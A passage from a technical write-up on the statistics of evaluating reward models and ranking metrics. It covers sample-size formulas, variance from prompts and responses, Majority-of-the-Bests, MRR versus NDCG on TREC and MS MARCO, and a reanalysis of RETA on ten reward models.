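P = 7.85 × (prompt variance + response variance / m) / gap²

Both variances here refer to the difference between the two entrants. For best-of-16 with the 0.30 and 0.40 scorers, each with its own pool, the gap is 0.35 points on a ten-point scale and the response variance is 7.30. Suppose the true gap varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1 point, so the prompt variance is 1.

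| Labelled responses per prompt (N) | Effective number (m) | Prompts needed | Labels per scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 520 | 8,300 |
| 32 | 3 | 220 | 7,000 |
| 64 | 7 | 130 | 8,300 |
| 256 | 30 | 80 | 20,000 |

Of these four pool sizes, 32 requires the fewest labels. A pool of 256 makes sense only if prompts are scarce or the evaluator also wants scores at larger n. Even with unlimited responses, the evaluator would need at least 63 prompts.

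If the true gap varied with a standard deviation of 3 points instead, a pool of 16 would need about 1,030 prompts and a pool of 256 about 580. The larger pool would need about 44% fewer prompts but nine times as many labels, so the money would be better spent on new prompts.

Miller uses the formula to recommend that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000 questions. In the supporting example, detecting a gap of 3 percentage points between models with no response noise takes 969 questions. Because of an arithmetic slip, the example uses a variance of 1/9 for the difference. The stated assumptions give 1/12, which lowers the requirement to 727 questions. That is still the same order of magnitude, and many benchmarks are smaller, such as HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems.

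#### Estimating the two variances

An evaluator can estimate both variances from a pilot run, but the observed spread of scores across prompts includes leftover response noise, so it overstates the prompt variance. Wang tested this on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by drawing five answers per question from a store of 1,000. Without a correction, the estimated prompt variance for the difference between two models had a relative error of about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions. Subtracting the leftover noise reduced the error to an acceptable level.

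Wang also measured both parts of the noise across many benchmarks and more than 100,000 pairs of models. For models compared on the same questions, response noise was usually larger than question noise. On MATH500, the standard error from questions was typically less than half of that from responses. These results come from tasks with right or wrong answers and mostly from plain averages, so they may not carry over to best-of-n scores on open-ended prompts. They suggest that evaluators who record one response per question often don't reduce the larger part of the noise.

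Lowering the model's sampling temperature makes its answers less varied, which reduces response noise but doesn't necessarily reduce the total noise. On the coding benchmark CRUXEval, Wang found that response noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and question noise at 0.2, while the total was about the same. Miller advises against lowering the temperature because it can turn noise that averaging would remove into noise that averaging can't remove, and because it changes the model under test. In best-of-n, it can also make the candidates nearly identical, which leaves the scorer little to choose from.

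New prompts also help less if they resemble the old ones. Miller found that the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, was three times as large when the calculation accounted for questions sharing a passage.

### Why the same prompts and pools help

Pairing, which means testing both entrants on the same prompts, helps less when more response noise remains. In the example with the 0.30 and 0.40 scorers, suppose each scorer's best-of-16 score varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the scorers faced different prompts, the prompt variance of the difference would be 4 + 4 = 8. On the same prompts it is only 1, the value assumed above. With pools of 256, pairing reduces the number of prompts needed per scorer from about 520 to 80. With pools of 16, the number falls only from about 960 to 520, because most of the remaining noise comes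 from the responses.

Pairing and averaging therefore work best together. Wang's figures for HumanEval show this for two typical models near 50% accuracy.

| Comparison | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| Different questions, one answer each | 11 points |
| Different questions, averaged answers | 8 points |
| Same questions, one answer each | 8 points |
| Same questions, averaged answers | 2–4 points |

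The gain is larger for closely related models. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks. The standard error from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of that from the answers. By averaging 36 answers per task, one could detect a difference about a quarter as large.

Scorers can also share a candidate pool, which reduces the response variance more when their rankings are similar. With N = 256 and n = 16, sharing removes about 12% of this variance even if the two rankings are unrelated, and all of it if they are identical.

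Pairing helps only if the evaluator computes the uncertainty of the difference directly. Two separate error bars can overlap even when one entrant is reliably ahead on the same prompts. Bhatnagar's bootstrap keeps the pairs together by drawing one set of prompts at a time and using it for every model and picker. A leaderboard with one error bar per model can't show the uncertainty of a difference, because that depends on which two models are being compared.

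### Resampling the choice itself

The all-subsets estimator gives a steadier estimate of the average result, but each user still gets a single draw. In *Majority of the Bests*, Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025) measured how much that draw varies. They generated 1,400 answers to each of 500 mathematics questions with Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, and used the reward model ArmoRM to select among them. On about 175 of the questions, best-of-64 had between a 10% and a 90% chance of returning the correct answer. A single best-of-64 run over all 500 questions therefore has a standard error of up to 1.7 percentage points from random variation in the responses alone.

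Adding more candidates does not always remove this randomness. In one theoretical example, the scorer gives correct answers one extra point and adds exponentially distributed noise to every score. If the noise averages one point and the model is right 30% of the time, the success rate of best-of-N rises toward a limit of 54% as N grows.

Their proposed remedy, Majority-of-the-Bests, applies the bootstrap to the responses to one question. It draws many samples of m responses with replacement from the N available, finds the scorer's favourite in each, and returns the final answer that wins most often. The code library scorio includes an example with six responses:

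| Final answer | B | A | A | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer value | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Chance of winning a sample of two | 11/36 | 9/36 | 7/36 | 5/36 | 3/36 | 1/36 |

Best-of-6 returns B because of one high score. In samples of two, A wins 58% of the time and B 39%, so Majority-of-the-Bests returns A. As with the all-subsets estimator, a formula gives these chances exactly, so there is no need to resample.

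The sample size m has to be smaller than the pool size N. If they are equal, the top-scored response appears in about 63% of the samples and is chosen whenever it appears, so the original choice always looks fairly secure. An evaluator who resamples whole pools to check a best-of-N result would be falsely reassured in the same way. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the method correctly estimates the distribution of best-of-m choices if m grows with N but m/N approaches zero. In their tests, setting m to the square root of N worked about as well as choosing m from the data.

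The paper compares the method with best-of-128 in 30 combinations of five benchmarks, three language models and two reward models. The abstract reports improvements in 25 of them, but the detailed results show 23 gains, two ties and five losses. The largest gain was on MATH500 with Llama 3.1 8B and ArmoRM, where accuracy rose from 51.6% to 62.9%. No loss exceeded 0.9 points. Accuracy improved in all 18 combinations on the two harder mathematics sets and the chemistry set. Results on grade-school mathematics and common-sense questions were mixed.

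With a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, the method beat best-of-128 in 14 of 15 combinations. An older method, which adds up the scores of all responses that reach the same final answer, did even better in five of the 15. The advantage over best-of-n therefore seems to come largely from using more than one response, and less from how this method uses them.

Majority-of-the-Bests needs final answers that can be counted, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter, so it does not work for essays or advice. It also makes errors more consistent, because if the answer the scorer picks most often is wrong, the method returns it almost every time, whereas best-of-n would sometimes return the right answer by luck. And because the method changes which answer the user receives, its accuracy doesn't measure the accuracy of a product that uses ordinary best-of-n.

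## Reciprocal rank and NDCG

The best-of-n score is the quality of the top-ranked response, while reciprocal rank is based on the position of an item already labelled as good. Both depend on one item per prompt, but reciprocal rank also depends on how steeply its formula discounts lower positions. NDCG discounts them less steeply and can count more than one item if more than one is labelled.

### The two formulas

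Reciprocal rank is 1 / p, where p is the position of the first relevant item. Benchmarks usually add a cutoff. MRR@10, for example, gives zero to any list with no relevant item in its first ten places. Relevant items after the first do not affect the score.

NDCG uses all the labelled items down to its cutoff, k. Each item has a gain, which is its relevance label expressed as a number. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, give the usual form:

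DCG@k = sum over positions r from 1 to k of (gain of the item at r) / log₂(r + 1)

NDCG@k = DCG@k / (DCG@k of the best possible ordering)

With a single relevant item, the sum has one term, which gives the 1 / log₂(1 + p) used earlier. When many items have graded labels, the first-place item contributes only one of several terms.

If the reference scores for the four answers about autumn leaves (9, 5, 7 and 4) serve as gains, the order A, B, C, D has an NDCG of 0.99, and moving B above A lowers it only to 0.90. If A alone counts as relevant, the same swap lowers NDCG from 1 to 0.63.

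Older studies may use a different discount. *The Effect of Pooling and Evaluation Depth on Metric Stability* (Webber, Moffat and Zobel, 2010) uses the original formula, which divides by log₂ of the position itself from second place onwards. Since log₂ 2 is 1, first and second place have equal weight, and swapping the items in those places does not change the score.

### What it costs to slip from first place

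| Position of the only relevant item | Reciprocal rank | NDCG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.15 |

When the relevant item slips from first to second place, reciprocal rank falls by 0.50 and NDCG falls by 0.37. The smaller drop doesn't by itself make NDCG steadier. Suppose the relevant item is always first or second, and s is the share of queries on which it is first. Then MRR is 0.50 + 0.50s and NDCG is 0.63 + 0.37s. Compared with MRR, NDCG shrinks the gap between two models and the noise in that gap by the same factor, so both metrics have the same chance of ranking the models correctly.

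The metrics differ only when the item sometimes lands further down. Moving it from 10th to 100th place lowers reciprocal rank by 0.09 and NDCG by 0.14. Suppose one search engine puts the relevant page first on half the queries and 20th on the rest, while another always puts it second. The first engine scores higher on MRR, 0.525 to 0.500, but lower on NDCG, 0.61 to 0.63. More queries would not change this, because the two formulas score the same results differently.

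### A random ordering of 256 items

A scorer that orders items at random gives a baseline. Take a pool of 256 responses, the size that Chen and colleagues used to test reward models, with one relevant response that is equally likely to be in any position. The mean reciprocal rank is

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/256) / 256 = 6.124 / 256 = 0.024

The mean of the squares is 1.641 / 256 = 0.0064, so the standard deviation is √(0.0064 − 0.024²) = 0.076, about three times the mean.

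Most of that spread comes from the rare draws that put the item first. These are one in 256 orderings, but they account for 61% of the mean square of the reciprocal rank. Over 100 prompts, one such draw adds 0.01 to the MRR, about 40% of its expected value, and the chance of at least one is roughly a third.

NDCG for the same random orderings has a mean of 0.164 and a standard deviation of 0.077. The standard deviation is almost identical to that of reciprocal rank, but smaller relative to the mean because NDCG's mean is higher. A fair comparison has to test how well each metric detects an improvement over random ordering, and the result depends on the kind of improvement.

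Suppose a slightly better scorer always places the relevant item in the top half of the list, but at a random position within that half. NDCG rises by 0.032 and MRR by 0.019. Given the noise in each metric, MRR needs about three times as many prompts as NDCG to detect the improvement with the same confidence. If the better scorer instead puts the item first on 5% of prompts and ranks it at random on the others, MRR needs about 8% fewer prompts than NDCG. So NDCG is much better at detecting improvements in the middle of the list, and MRR is slightly better at detecting extra first places.

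### Experiments with about fifty queries

Much of the evidence on metric error comes from the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Research groups submit ranked lists for the same queries, which TREC calls topics, and assessors label the documents.

*Evaluating Evaluation Measure Stability* (Buckley and Voorhees, 2000) measured the error rates of metrics, meaning how often one set of queries puts two search systems in the opposite order from another set. It compared metrics that use different amounts of the ranked list. Precision at 30 is the share of the first 30 documents that are relevant. Average precision averages the precision at the position of each relevant document, counting zero for each one the system missed. Precision at 30 had about twice the error rate of average precision.

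They concluded that a good experiment needs at least 25 queries and preferably 50. Precision at 10 needs many more than 50, unless the experimenter accepts only very large differences as real. According to Webber and colleagues' summary of the results, precision and recall over the first 1,000 documents were the most stable metrics, while shallow metrics such as precision at 10 were the least stable.

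The remaining error also depends on the size of the observed gap. In *The Effect of Topic Set Size on Retrieval Experiment Error*, Voorhees and Buckley (2002) used TREC results to estimate how likely a second set of queries of the same size would be to lead to a different conclusion, given the number of queries and the difference in scores. They computed these rates directly for sets of up to 25 queries and extrapolated for larger sets. The rates were higher than they had expected.

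Precision at 10 uses ten documents, so these results bear on single-item metrics only indirectly. An earlier study by Webber and colleagues, which included reciprocal rank, ranked systems on one random set of topics and used Kendall's correlation to compare that order with the order on another set. Average precision and NDCG predicted the order on the second set best, and precision at 10 and reciprocal rank predicted it worst.

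Their 2010 study measured discriminative power, the share of system pairs whose scores differ significantly under a paired t-test. Averaged over five TREC collections, it was 0.70 for NDCG over the first 1,000 documents, 0.68 for average precision over the same depth, and 0.59 for precision at 10. These figures understate how much the metrics differ on systems of similar quality, because many of the pairs combine a weak system with a strong one, and any metric can separate those.

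The depth of the list mattered more than the formula, though NDCG had a slight advantage at equal depth. NDCG@10 ranked the systems almost exactly as another top-heavy metric did, and its ranking was less similar to that of NDCG@1000. Most leaderboards today report NDCG@10, so older findings that NDCG@1000 is stable don't necessarily apply to them.

### The MS MARCO leaderboards

MS MARCO has far more queries than TREC, but most have only one labelled document. For those queries, reciprocal rank and NDCG are both single-item metrics. In *MS MARCO*, Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2021) examined the dataset's two public leaderboards, one for ranking whole web pages and one for ranking short passages. They ran 1,000 bootstrap trials over each leaderboard's queries, ranking the entrants by MRR.

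| Place on the public leaderboard | Kept its place, documents | Kept its place, passages |
|---|---|---|
| First | 91.2% | 72.7% |
| Second | 61.7% | 62.5% |
| Third | 36.8% | 83.9% |
| Fourth | 27.0% | 47.0% |
| Fifth | 22.9% | 34.0% |

Neither leader ever fell below third, and the official baseline stayed 38th in every trial. Most of the uncertainty was about the order of neighbouring entrants. Craswell and colleagues concluded that the leaderboard was quite stable and that the top document entrant was not there by luck.

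An entrant can take 91.2% of first places without having a statistically significant lead. Lin and colleagues compared the top two document entrants from the same period, whose MRR differed by 0.011, and a t-test gave a p-value of 0.15. If the difference is roughly normal, that p-value means the leader would beat the runner-up in about 92% of resamples.

#### How large a gain had to be

The earlier improvements on the document leaderboard were also hard to establish. The p-values below come from Lin and colleagues' comparisons with the first leader and are not corrected for multiple comparisons. A Bonferroni correction for their ten comparisons lowers the usual threshold of 0.05 to 0.005.

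| New leader | Gain over the first, in points | t-test | Signed-rank test | Rank-sum test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| Third | 1.5 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Fourth | 1.8 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.0005 |
| Fifth | 2.4 | 0.0008 | 0.0005 | 0.00002 |

After the correction, the second and third leaders' gains are not significant on any test. The fourth leader's gain of 1.8 points is significant on the rank-sum test, which compares the two sets of values without pairing them by query, but not on the other two tests.

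The gaps and t-test results imply a standard error of about 0.75 points for a difference between two entrants, which is large for a test with 5,793 queries. On a single query, the difference in reciprocal rank between two entrants can range from −1 to 1, and moving one document between first and second place changes it by 0.5.

#### The 45 held-out queries

Every entrant on the document leaderboard also submitted rankings for 45 queries that did not count towards the public score. Craswell and colleagues bootstrapped these as well and averaged each entrant's rank over the trials. With the usual MS MARCO labels, the public leader came fourth on average by MRR and third by NDCG@10. With TREC assessors' fuller labels for the same queries, it came fifth by MRR and sixth by NDCG@10.

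One possible cause is overfitting, since groups can use their public scores to guide their next submission. The rules allowed two submissions a month, and the three most active institutions had made 12, 11 and 7. The leader came from an institution that had made only two, so it probably did not overfit through its own repeated attempts. But groups also share code and ideas, so the field as a whole can adapt to one set of test queries. Some entrants may also have trained on the previous year's TREC labels, which would give them an advantage on the new ones.

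Forty-five queries are also too few to settle the question. Going from 5,793 queries to 45 multiplies the standard error by 11, to about 8.5 points. The first and tenth leaders, separated by six months of progress, were only 5.2 points apart. If the held-out queries vary as much as the public ones, a 45-query test would put the tenth leader above the first only about 73% of the time. In addition, an entrant that starts in first place can only move down. Its fall to fourth is therefore compatible with both overfitting and sampling noise.

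#### MRR against NDCG@10

To compare the two metrics, Craswell and colleagues split the queries into random halves 100 times. They counted the two halves as agreeing on a pair of entrants if the same entrant won in both and the difference was significant in both or in neither.

| Significance test, document ranking | Agreement with MRR | Agreement with NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign test | 93.3% | 94.9% |
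| Rank-sum test | 92.1% | 92.2% |
| Signed-rank test | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| t-test | 91.7% | 91.8% |

NDCG@10 did slightly better on three of the four tests, but only the sign test showed an advantage of more than 0.1 percentage points. Small differences make sense because both metrics depend on the position of the same document. NDCG's advantage at TREC came largely from using hundreds of positions, but here it can use only one.

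### When entrants tie

A metric may fail to rank entrants because it is noisy or because it gives many of them the same score. In *Best-Case Retrieval Evaluation*, Diaz (2023) counted how often two systems had equal reciprocal ranks on the same query. For the document-ranking task in TREC's 2021 Deep Learning track, they tied 81% of the time. That track had an average of about 190 relevant documents per query, so most good systems ranked one of them first and scored 1.

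More relevance labels therefore make reciprocal rank less informative once systems are good. On that task, reciprocal rank separated only 4.5% of system pairs in a significance test that corrects for the number of pairs. Diaz proposes breaking ties by the position of the second relevant document, then the third, and so on. This method left 0.2% of comparisons tied and separated 6.4% of pairs. It separated more pairs than reciprocal rank on 15 of 18 search and recommendation benchmarks. It can't break ties when only one item is labeled relevant.

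Diaz also tested how well the later relevant items predict which ranking places its first relevant item higher. For each pair of rankings that differed in reciprocal rank, Diaz hid the first relevant item in both and compared the rest. This comparison favoured the same ranking as reciprocal rank in 84–93% of cases on search benchmarks and 59–79% on recommendation benchmarks. Part of this agreement is automatic because the second relevant item must come after the first, so a late first item means a late second one.

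NDCG@10 produces ties when there are too few labels. Schmidt and colleagues ran 14 rerankers, models that reorder the documents found by a first search. They looked for queries on which all 14 scored 1, all scored 0, or at least half of the 91 pairs tied.

| Benchmark | Relevance labels | Queries with one of these failures |
|---|---|---|
| NanoBEIR | Relevant or not | 45.6% |
| BRIGHT | Relevant or not | 30.7% |
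| ViDoRe v3 | Three grades | 23.1% |
| TREC Deep Learning 2019 | Four grades | 7.0% |
| TREC Deep Learning 2020 | Four grades | 5.6% |

The failures are much rarer on the TREC tracks, where assessors graded many passages per query. The benchmarks also differ in difficulty, so the grading scale may not explain the whole gap.

Avoiding ties was not enough to produce a reliable ranking. NDCG@10 with the TREC grades separated only 14 of the 91 pairs in 2019 and 37 in 2020, because these tracks had 43 and 54 queries. On NanoBEIR, which has about 50 queries per dataset and frequent ties, NDCG@10 separated 34.1% of pairs on average.

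Schmidt and colleagues replaced the labels with finer ones from a language model, which raised the NanoBEIR figure to 63.5%. The new labels also moved the reranker zerank-2 from last place to first. More separation doesn't prove the new order is right, so they asked 46 people to grade documents without knowing which reranker had chosen them. In 185 comparisons, only one of the two metrics agreed with the annotators' preference, and in 72.4% of these it was the metric with the new labels. Chance would give about 53%.

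The annotators also disagreed with many of the original labels. They rated 37.5% of the documents marked relevant as not useful, and 27.8% of those without a relevant label as useful. Adding queries to a benchmark makes its scores more precise but doesn't correct errors like these. Cohere, which did the work, sells two of the 14 rerankers, though both ranked lower on NanoBEIR under the new labels.

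### Repeating the judgments

In a recent experiment reported in *RARE*, Cho and Lee (2026) found that MRR varied less than NDCG@3 across repeated runs. They had language models rank the sentences in 100 Wikipedia passages by how useful they would be as evidence for answering questions, then compared the rankings with sentences that people had marked as evidence. They tried seven ways of prompting and combining scores with both GPT-5 Nano and GPT-5, and repeated each ranking five times. In all 14 cases, MRR had a lower coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) than NDCG@3. With their preferred method on GPT-5 Nano, it was 1.7% for MRR and 3.2% for NDCG@3.

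Cho and Lee suggest that the position of the single best item is more stable than the combined quality of the top three. NDCG@3's cutoff probably also contributes to the difference in stability. If a passage has one relevant sentence and it drops from third to fourth place, NDCG@3 falls from 0.5 to 0, while reciprocal rank without a cutoff falls from 0.33 to 0.25.

This result doesn't contradict the TREC and MS MARCO findings, because Cho and Lee kept the passages fixed and repeated only the judging. Their figures measure the language model's randomness and leave out the variation between queries that Buckley and Voorhees measured and the MS MARCO bootstrap simulates. A metric can be steadier than another under one of these sources of noise and less steady under the other. Cho and Lee also used a cutoff of 3, while the TREC studies used cutoffs of up to 1,000. The failures that Schmidt and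 colleagues counted come from sparse labels and would remain even if the queries and judgments stayed the same.

A low coefficient of variation also doesn't guarantee a reliable ranking, because it ignores the gap between the methods' scores. Dividing the gap between two methods by the standard deviation of their difference accounts for both the gap and the variation. For GPT-5 Nano, comparing Cho and Lee's preferred method with a simple prompt that lists no criteria gives a ratio of 4.7 for NDCG@3 and 4.2 for MRR, so NDCG@3 separates them slightly better. Comparing one prompt for all criteria with a separate prompt for each, both with plain averaging, gives 2.1 for NDCG@3 and 2.7 for MRR. These ratios are rough because each method has only five runs, but neither metric separates the methods better in both comparisons.

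### Whether reciprocal ranks may be averaged

Some researchers object to MRR on more basic grounds. An average makes sense only on an interval scale, where equal differences mean the same thing everywhere, as one degree Celsius does. Moving a document from second place to first adds 0.50 to reciprocal rank, but moving it from third to second adds only 0.17. Fuhr therefore argued that averaging reciprocal ranks is not meaningful, and Ferrante and colleagues extended the objection to most search metrics, including NDCG.

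Their formal argument is about which scores are possible. With three documents in a list, reciprocal rank can only be 1, 0.50, 0.33 or 0. The scores 0.50 and 0.33 are 0.17 apart, but no list can score 0.83, which is 0.17 below 1. Ferrante and colleagues recommend either replacing the scores with evenly spaced ranks or using only their order, with medians and tests that don't require an interval scale.

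Sakai replied that this reasoning would rule out many metrics that are useful in practice. Craswell and colleagues accept that nobody has shown MRR or NDCG to be an interval scale, but they disagree about what the scale should measure. They argue that equal steps in a metric should reflect equal steps in the value users perceive, even if no list can produce some of the scores. If users lose more between first and second place than between second and third, spacing the ranks evenly could make the metric less accurate. They recommend testing this in laboratory and online studies with real users.

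They also used the split-half experiment on document ranking to check whether the problem affects results. Agreement was above 91% on all four significance tests with mean reciprocal ranks and 80–81% with medians. The median probably did worse because it is too coarse. An entrant that puts the right document first on 49% of queries and one that does so on 30% can both have a median reciprocal rank of 0.50.

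High agreement shows that averaging gives repeatable results, but not that the average is meaningful. Webber and colleagues point out that a metric that ranked systems by name would be perfectly consistent across queries.

Lin and colleagues avoided the problem by using the position itself, which is proportional to the time a patient reader spends going down the list. For two queries, an engine that puts the right documents at positions 1 and 9 has the same average position as one that puts them at 4 and 6, but their MRRs are 0.56 and 0.21. When the right document is missing from the first 100 results, its position has no natural value, so Lin and colleagues kept those queries separate.

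On the real leaderboard, average position and reciprocal rank mostly led to the same conclusions, but counting missing documents separately revealed a tradeoff between the top two entrants that MRR had hidden. The top entrant found the right document on 17% of queries where the runner-up missed it, and missed it on 12% where the runner-up found it. When both found it, the top entrant placed it lower, at an average position of 5.8 against 5.2. Which is better depends on how much worse it is to miss a document than to find it further down. MRR scores a missing document only 0.01 lower than one in 100th place, and Lin and colleagues note that justifying such a value would take evidence about users that the leaderboard does not have.

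## The best-versus-second-best test on ten reward models

Chen and colleagues ranked ten reward models by MRR and NDCG, then ranked them again using each model's second choice instead of its first. One model rose from ninth to second on MRR. They concluded that metrics based on a single response are too unstable to evaluate reward models, and they proposed RETA, which averages over a top fraction of the responses. Judging from their published means, however, 100 prompts are probably too few to show whether the changes in rank were more than chance.

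### The models, prompts and responses

Chen and colleagues drew the 100 prompts from the test split of Anthropic-Helpful, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies. To get varied prompts, they sampled with a determinantal point process, which rarely puts similar items in the same sample. Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote 256 responses to each prompt, and GPT-4 Turbo scored each response for correctness and helpfulness against a reference answer.

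Five of the ten reward models were public: Starling-7B, Deberta-0.3B, RAFT-3B, Pythia-1.4B and Ziya-7B. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. Chen and colleagues built the other five from Llama-2-7B and about 43,000 preference pairs. RMv1-7B, RMv2-7B and RMv3-7B differ in learning rate and other training settings. RM5H-7B has the same settings as RMv3-7B but produces five scores and averages them. RMEns-3x7B combines the outputs of RMv1-7B, RMv2-7B and RMv3-7B.

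These models are now old. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and none of the five public reward models is among the 21 top scorers listed in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark. The experiment is useful as a test of metrics, but it is little help in choosing a reward model today.

### What changed with the second choice

The reference scores rank the 256 responses to a prompt from best to worst. MRR and NDCG here depend on where the reward model's chosen response falls in that ranking.

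| Reward model | MRR, first choice | MRR, second choice | Place on MRR | Place on NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-7B | 0.138 | 0.124 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| RMEns-3x7B | 0.122 | 0.072 | 2 → 6 | 2 → 6 |
| RMv1-7B | 0.121 | 0.087 | 3 → 4 | 3 → 4 |
| RMv3-7B | 0.106 | 0.078 | 4 → 5 | 4 → 5 |
| RMv2-7B | 0.080 | 0.088 | 5 → 3 | 5 → 3 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.058 | 0.042 | 6 → 8 | 6 → 8 |
| Deberta-0.3B | 0.055 | 0.069 | 7 → 7 | 8 → 7 |
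| Ziya-7B | 0.053 | 0.026 | 8 → 10 | 9 → 10 |
| RM5H-7B | 0.051 | 0.094 | 9 → 2 | 7 → 2 |
| RAFT-3B | 0.047 | 0.032 | 10 → 9 | 10 → 9 |

The Spearman correlation between the two orders is 0.67 for NDCG and 0.52 for MRR, and the Kendall correlations are 0.47 and 0.38, respectively. Much of the disagreement comes from RM5H-7B. For the other nine models, the Spearman correlation is 0.82 on both metrics. MRR and NDCG use the same positions, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

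The reference scores also contain many ties. If every prompt had a single best response, a perfect scorer's second choice would have an MRR of 0.5. Chen and colleagues report 0.725, which implies that at least two responses shared the top reference score on 45 of the 100 prompts. On other prompts, the second-best response may have scored only a tenth of a point lower, but choosing it would still halve the reciprocal rank.

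### Whether 100 prompts could produce the change by chance

Chen and colleagues give no standard errors for these values, but the means allow a rough estimate. Suppose a reward model picks the best response on a few prompts and picks at random on the rest. A random pick from 256 responses has an expected reciprocal rank of 0.024, so an MRR of 0.051 would mean that the model picks the best response on about 3 in 100 prompts.

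| Reward model | Best responses, first choice | Best responses, second choice | Change in MRR | Standard error of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM5H-7B | about 3 | about 7 | +0.043 | 0.032 |
| RMEns-3x7B | about 10 | about 5 | −0.051 | 0.038 |

So four or five prompts are enough to account for each of the two largest moves in the ranking. Each change is about 1.4 standard errors or slightly less, and chance alone would produce a change that large roughly one time in six. The result depends somewhat on the assumption about good picks. If they were spread evenly over the five best responses, reciprocal rank would vary less, and each change would be about 1.7 standard errors.

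The gap between the two models changed more. The ensemble led by 0.072 on first choices and trailed by 0.022 on second choices, a change of 1.9 to 2.4 standard errors if the models' errors are independent. But this was the largest change among all 45 possible pairs, and a few changes of this size are likely to occur by chance in that many comparisons.

The full table leads to a similar conclusion. Noise accounts for between a third and a half of the variance in MRR across the ten models, so even if first and second choices measured the same ability, we would expect the two columns of MRR values to have a correlation of only about 0.5 to 0.7. The actual correlation, 0.67, is within that range.

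The experiment therefore doesn't show whether first and second choices rank reward models differently. By Miller's sample-size formula, detecting a real change as large as RM5H-7B's with 80% probability would take between 270 and 420 prompts. At the original price of about $2 per prompt, the labels would cost between $540 and $840.

### How RETA works

RETA is short for "reliable at η", where η (eta) is the fraction of responses to keep. For one prompt and η = 1/4, the calculation has four steps:

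1. The reward model scores a pool of n responses and sorts them.
2. The evaluator keeps the top quarter and averages their reference scores.
3. The pool grows without limit, so that the cutoff settles at the reward model's true 75th percentile.
4. The evaluator divides the result by the average reference score of all responses to that prompt.

RETA is the average of these ratios over all the prompts:

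RETA(η) = average over prompts of E[ J(a) | a is in the scorer's top fraction η ] / E[ J(a) ]

A value of 1 means the reward model does no better than random choice. Chen and colleagues prove that the limit exists if the reference scores are bounded and the cutoff does not jump at η.

For the four answers about autumn leaves, the top half averages 7 and the whole pool averages 6.25, so the ratio for η = 1/2 is 1.12. For η = 1/4, the top fraction contains only one answer, and swapping the two highest scorer values lowers the ratio from 1.44 to 0.80. RETA is stable only if the top fraction contains many responses.

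A real pool is finite, so Chen and colleagues estimate the limit by resampling. For every n from about 121 to 201, they draw n of the 256 labelled responses at random, find the top quarter of the draw, and repeat this 200 times. They then average the results. A small n puts the cutoff in the wrong place, and an n close to 256 gives nearly the same subset every time. Their plots are sometimes unstable above n = 250.

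Dividing by the pool average changes how much each prompt counts. A one-point gain adds 0.25 to the ratio if the pool averages 4, but only 0.125 if it averages 8. Chen and colleagues found that the undivided score tended to be lower on prompts whose responses had high perplexity, meaning the text was less predictable to the language model that generated it. The divided score varied less with perplexity. But the ratio depends on where the rating scale starts. If the scale ran from 0 to 9 instead of 1 to 10, the same four answers would give a ratio of 1.14 instead of 1.12 for η = 1/2.

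### RETA's ranking of the ten models

To check RETA, Chen and colleagues took the 64 responses to each prompt that each reward model scored highest. GPT-4 compared each response with an answer it had written itself, and the win rate is the share of comparisons that the selected responses won.

| Reward model | RETA, η = 1/4 | Win rate against GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect scorer | 1.184 | 52.9% |
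| Starling-7B | 1.063 | 32.9% |
| Deberta-0.3B | 1.061 | 30.6% |
| RMv1-7B | 1.057 | 30.8% |
| RM5H-7B | 1.056 | 30.0% |
| RMEns-3x7B | 1.056 | 30.5% |
| RMv3-7B | 1.055 | 30.0% |
| RMv2-7B | 1.054 | 30.5% |
| Ziya-7B | 1.039 | 27.6% |
| RAFT-3B | 1.036 | 27.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.032 | 27.1% |

The two orders have a Spearman correlation of 0.90. First-choice MRR correlates with the win rate at only 0.72, and first-choice NDCG at 0.68.

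The design of this comparison favours RETA because the top 64 of 256 responses are the same top quarter that RETA averages, and GPT-4 judged them in both cases. Chen and colleagues describe the win rate as a variant of RETA with different labels. The high correlation shows that RETA's ranking doesn't depend much on whether GPT-4 gives scores or makes comparisons, but not that RETA predicts the quality of a reward model's first choice. Testing that would require the win rate of first choices, preferably on new prompts.

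Most of the agreement comes from the gap between the bottom three models and the rest. Among the five models that Chen and colleagues trained, the correlation between RETA and the win rate is only 0.30, and the RETA scores differ by at most 0.003.

The normal model gives a rough estimate of how much of that difference could be noise. In this model, RETA's distance above 1 is proportional to ρ, the correlation between scorer values and quality within a prompt. Dividing each reward model's distance by the perfect scorer's gives a ρ of about 0.34 for Starling-7B, 0.31 for RM5H-7B and 0.18 for Pythia-1.4B. Because these scorers are weak, most of the variation in the quality of their chosen responses is random. The resulting noise in the difference between two RETA scores is about 0.002, before counting variation between prompts. RETA can therefore distinguish RMv2-7B from Ziya-7B, which are 0.015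 apart, but the order of the five in-house models could easily be due to chance.

RETA still separates reward models like these better than grading each one on its top response. In the normal model, grading Starling-7B and RM5H-7B on their top responses out of 256 would give a gap of about 0.014, with a standard error of nearly 0.02. With RETA at η = 1/4, the gap is only 0.006, but the standard error is a third of that. As in the earlier calculation with 16 candidates, averaging shrinks the standard error by more than it shrinks the gap.

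#### Twenty multi-turn conversations

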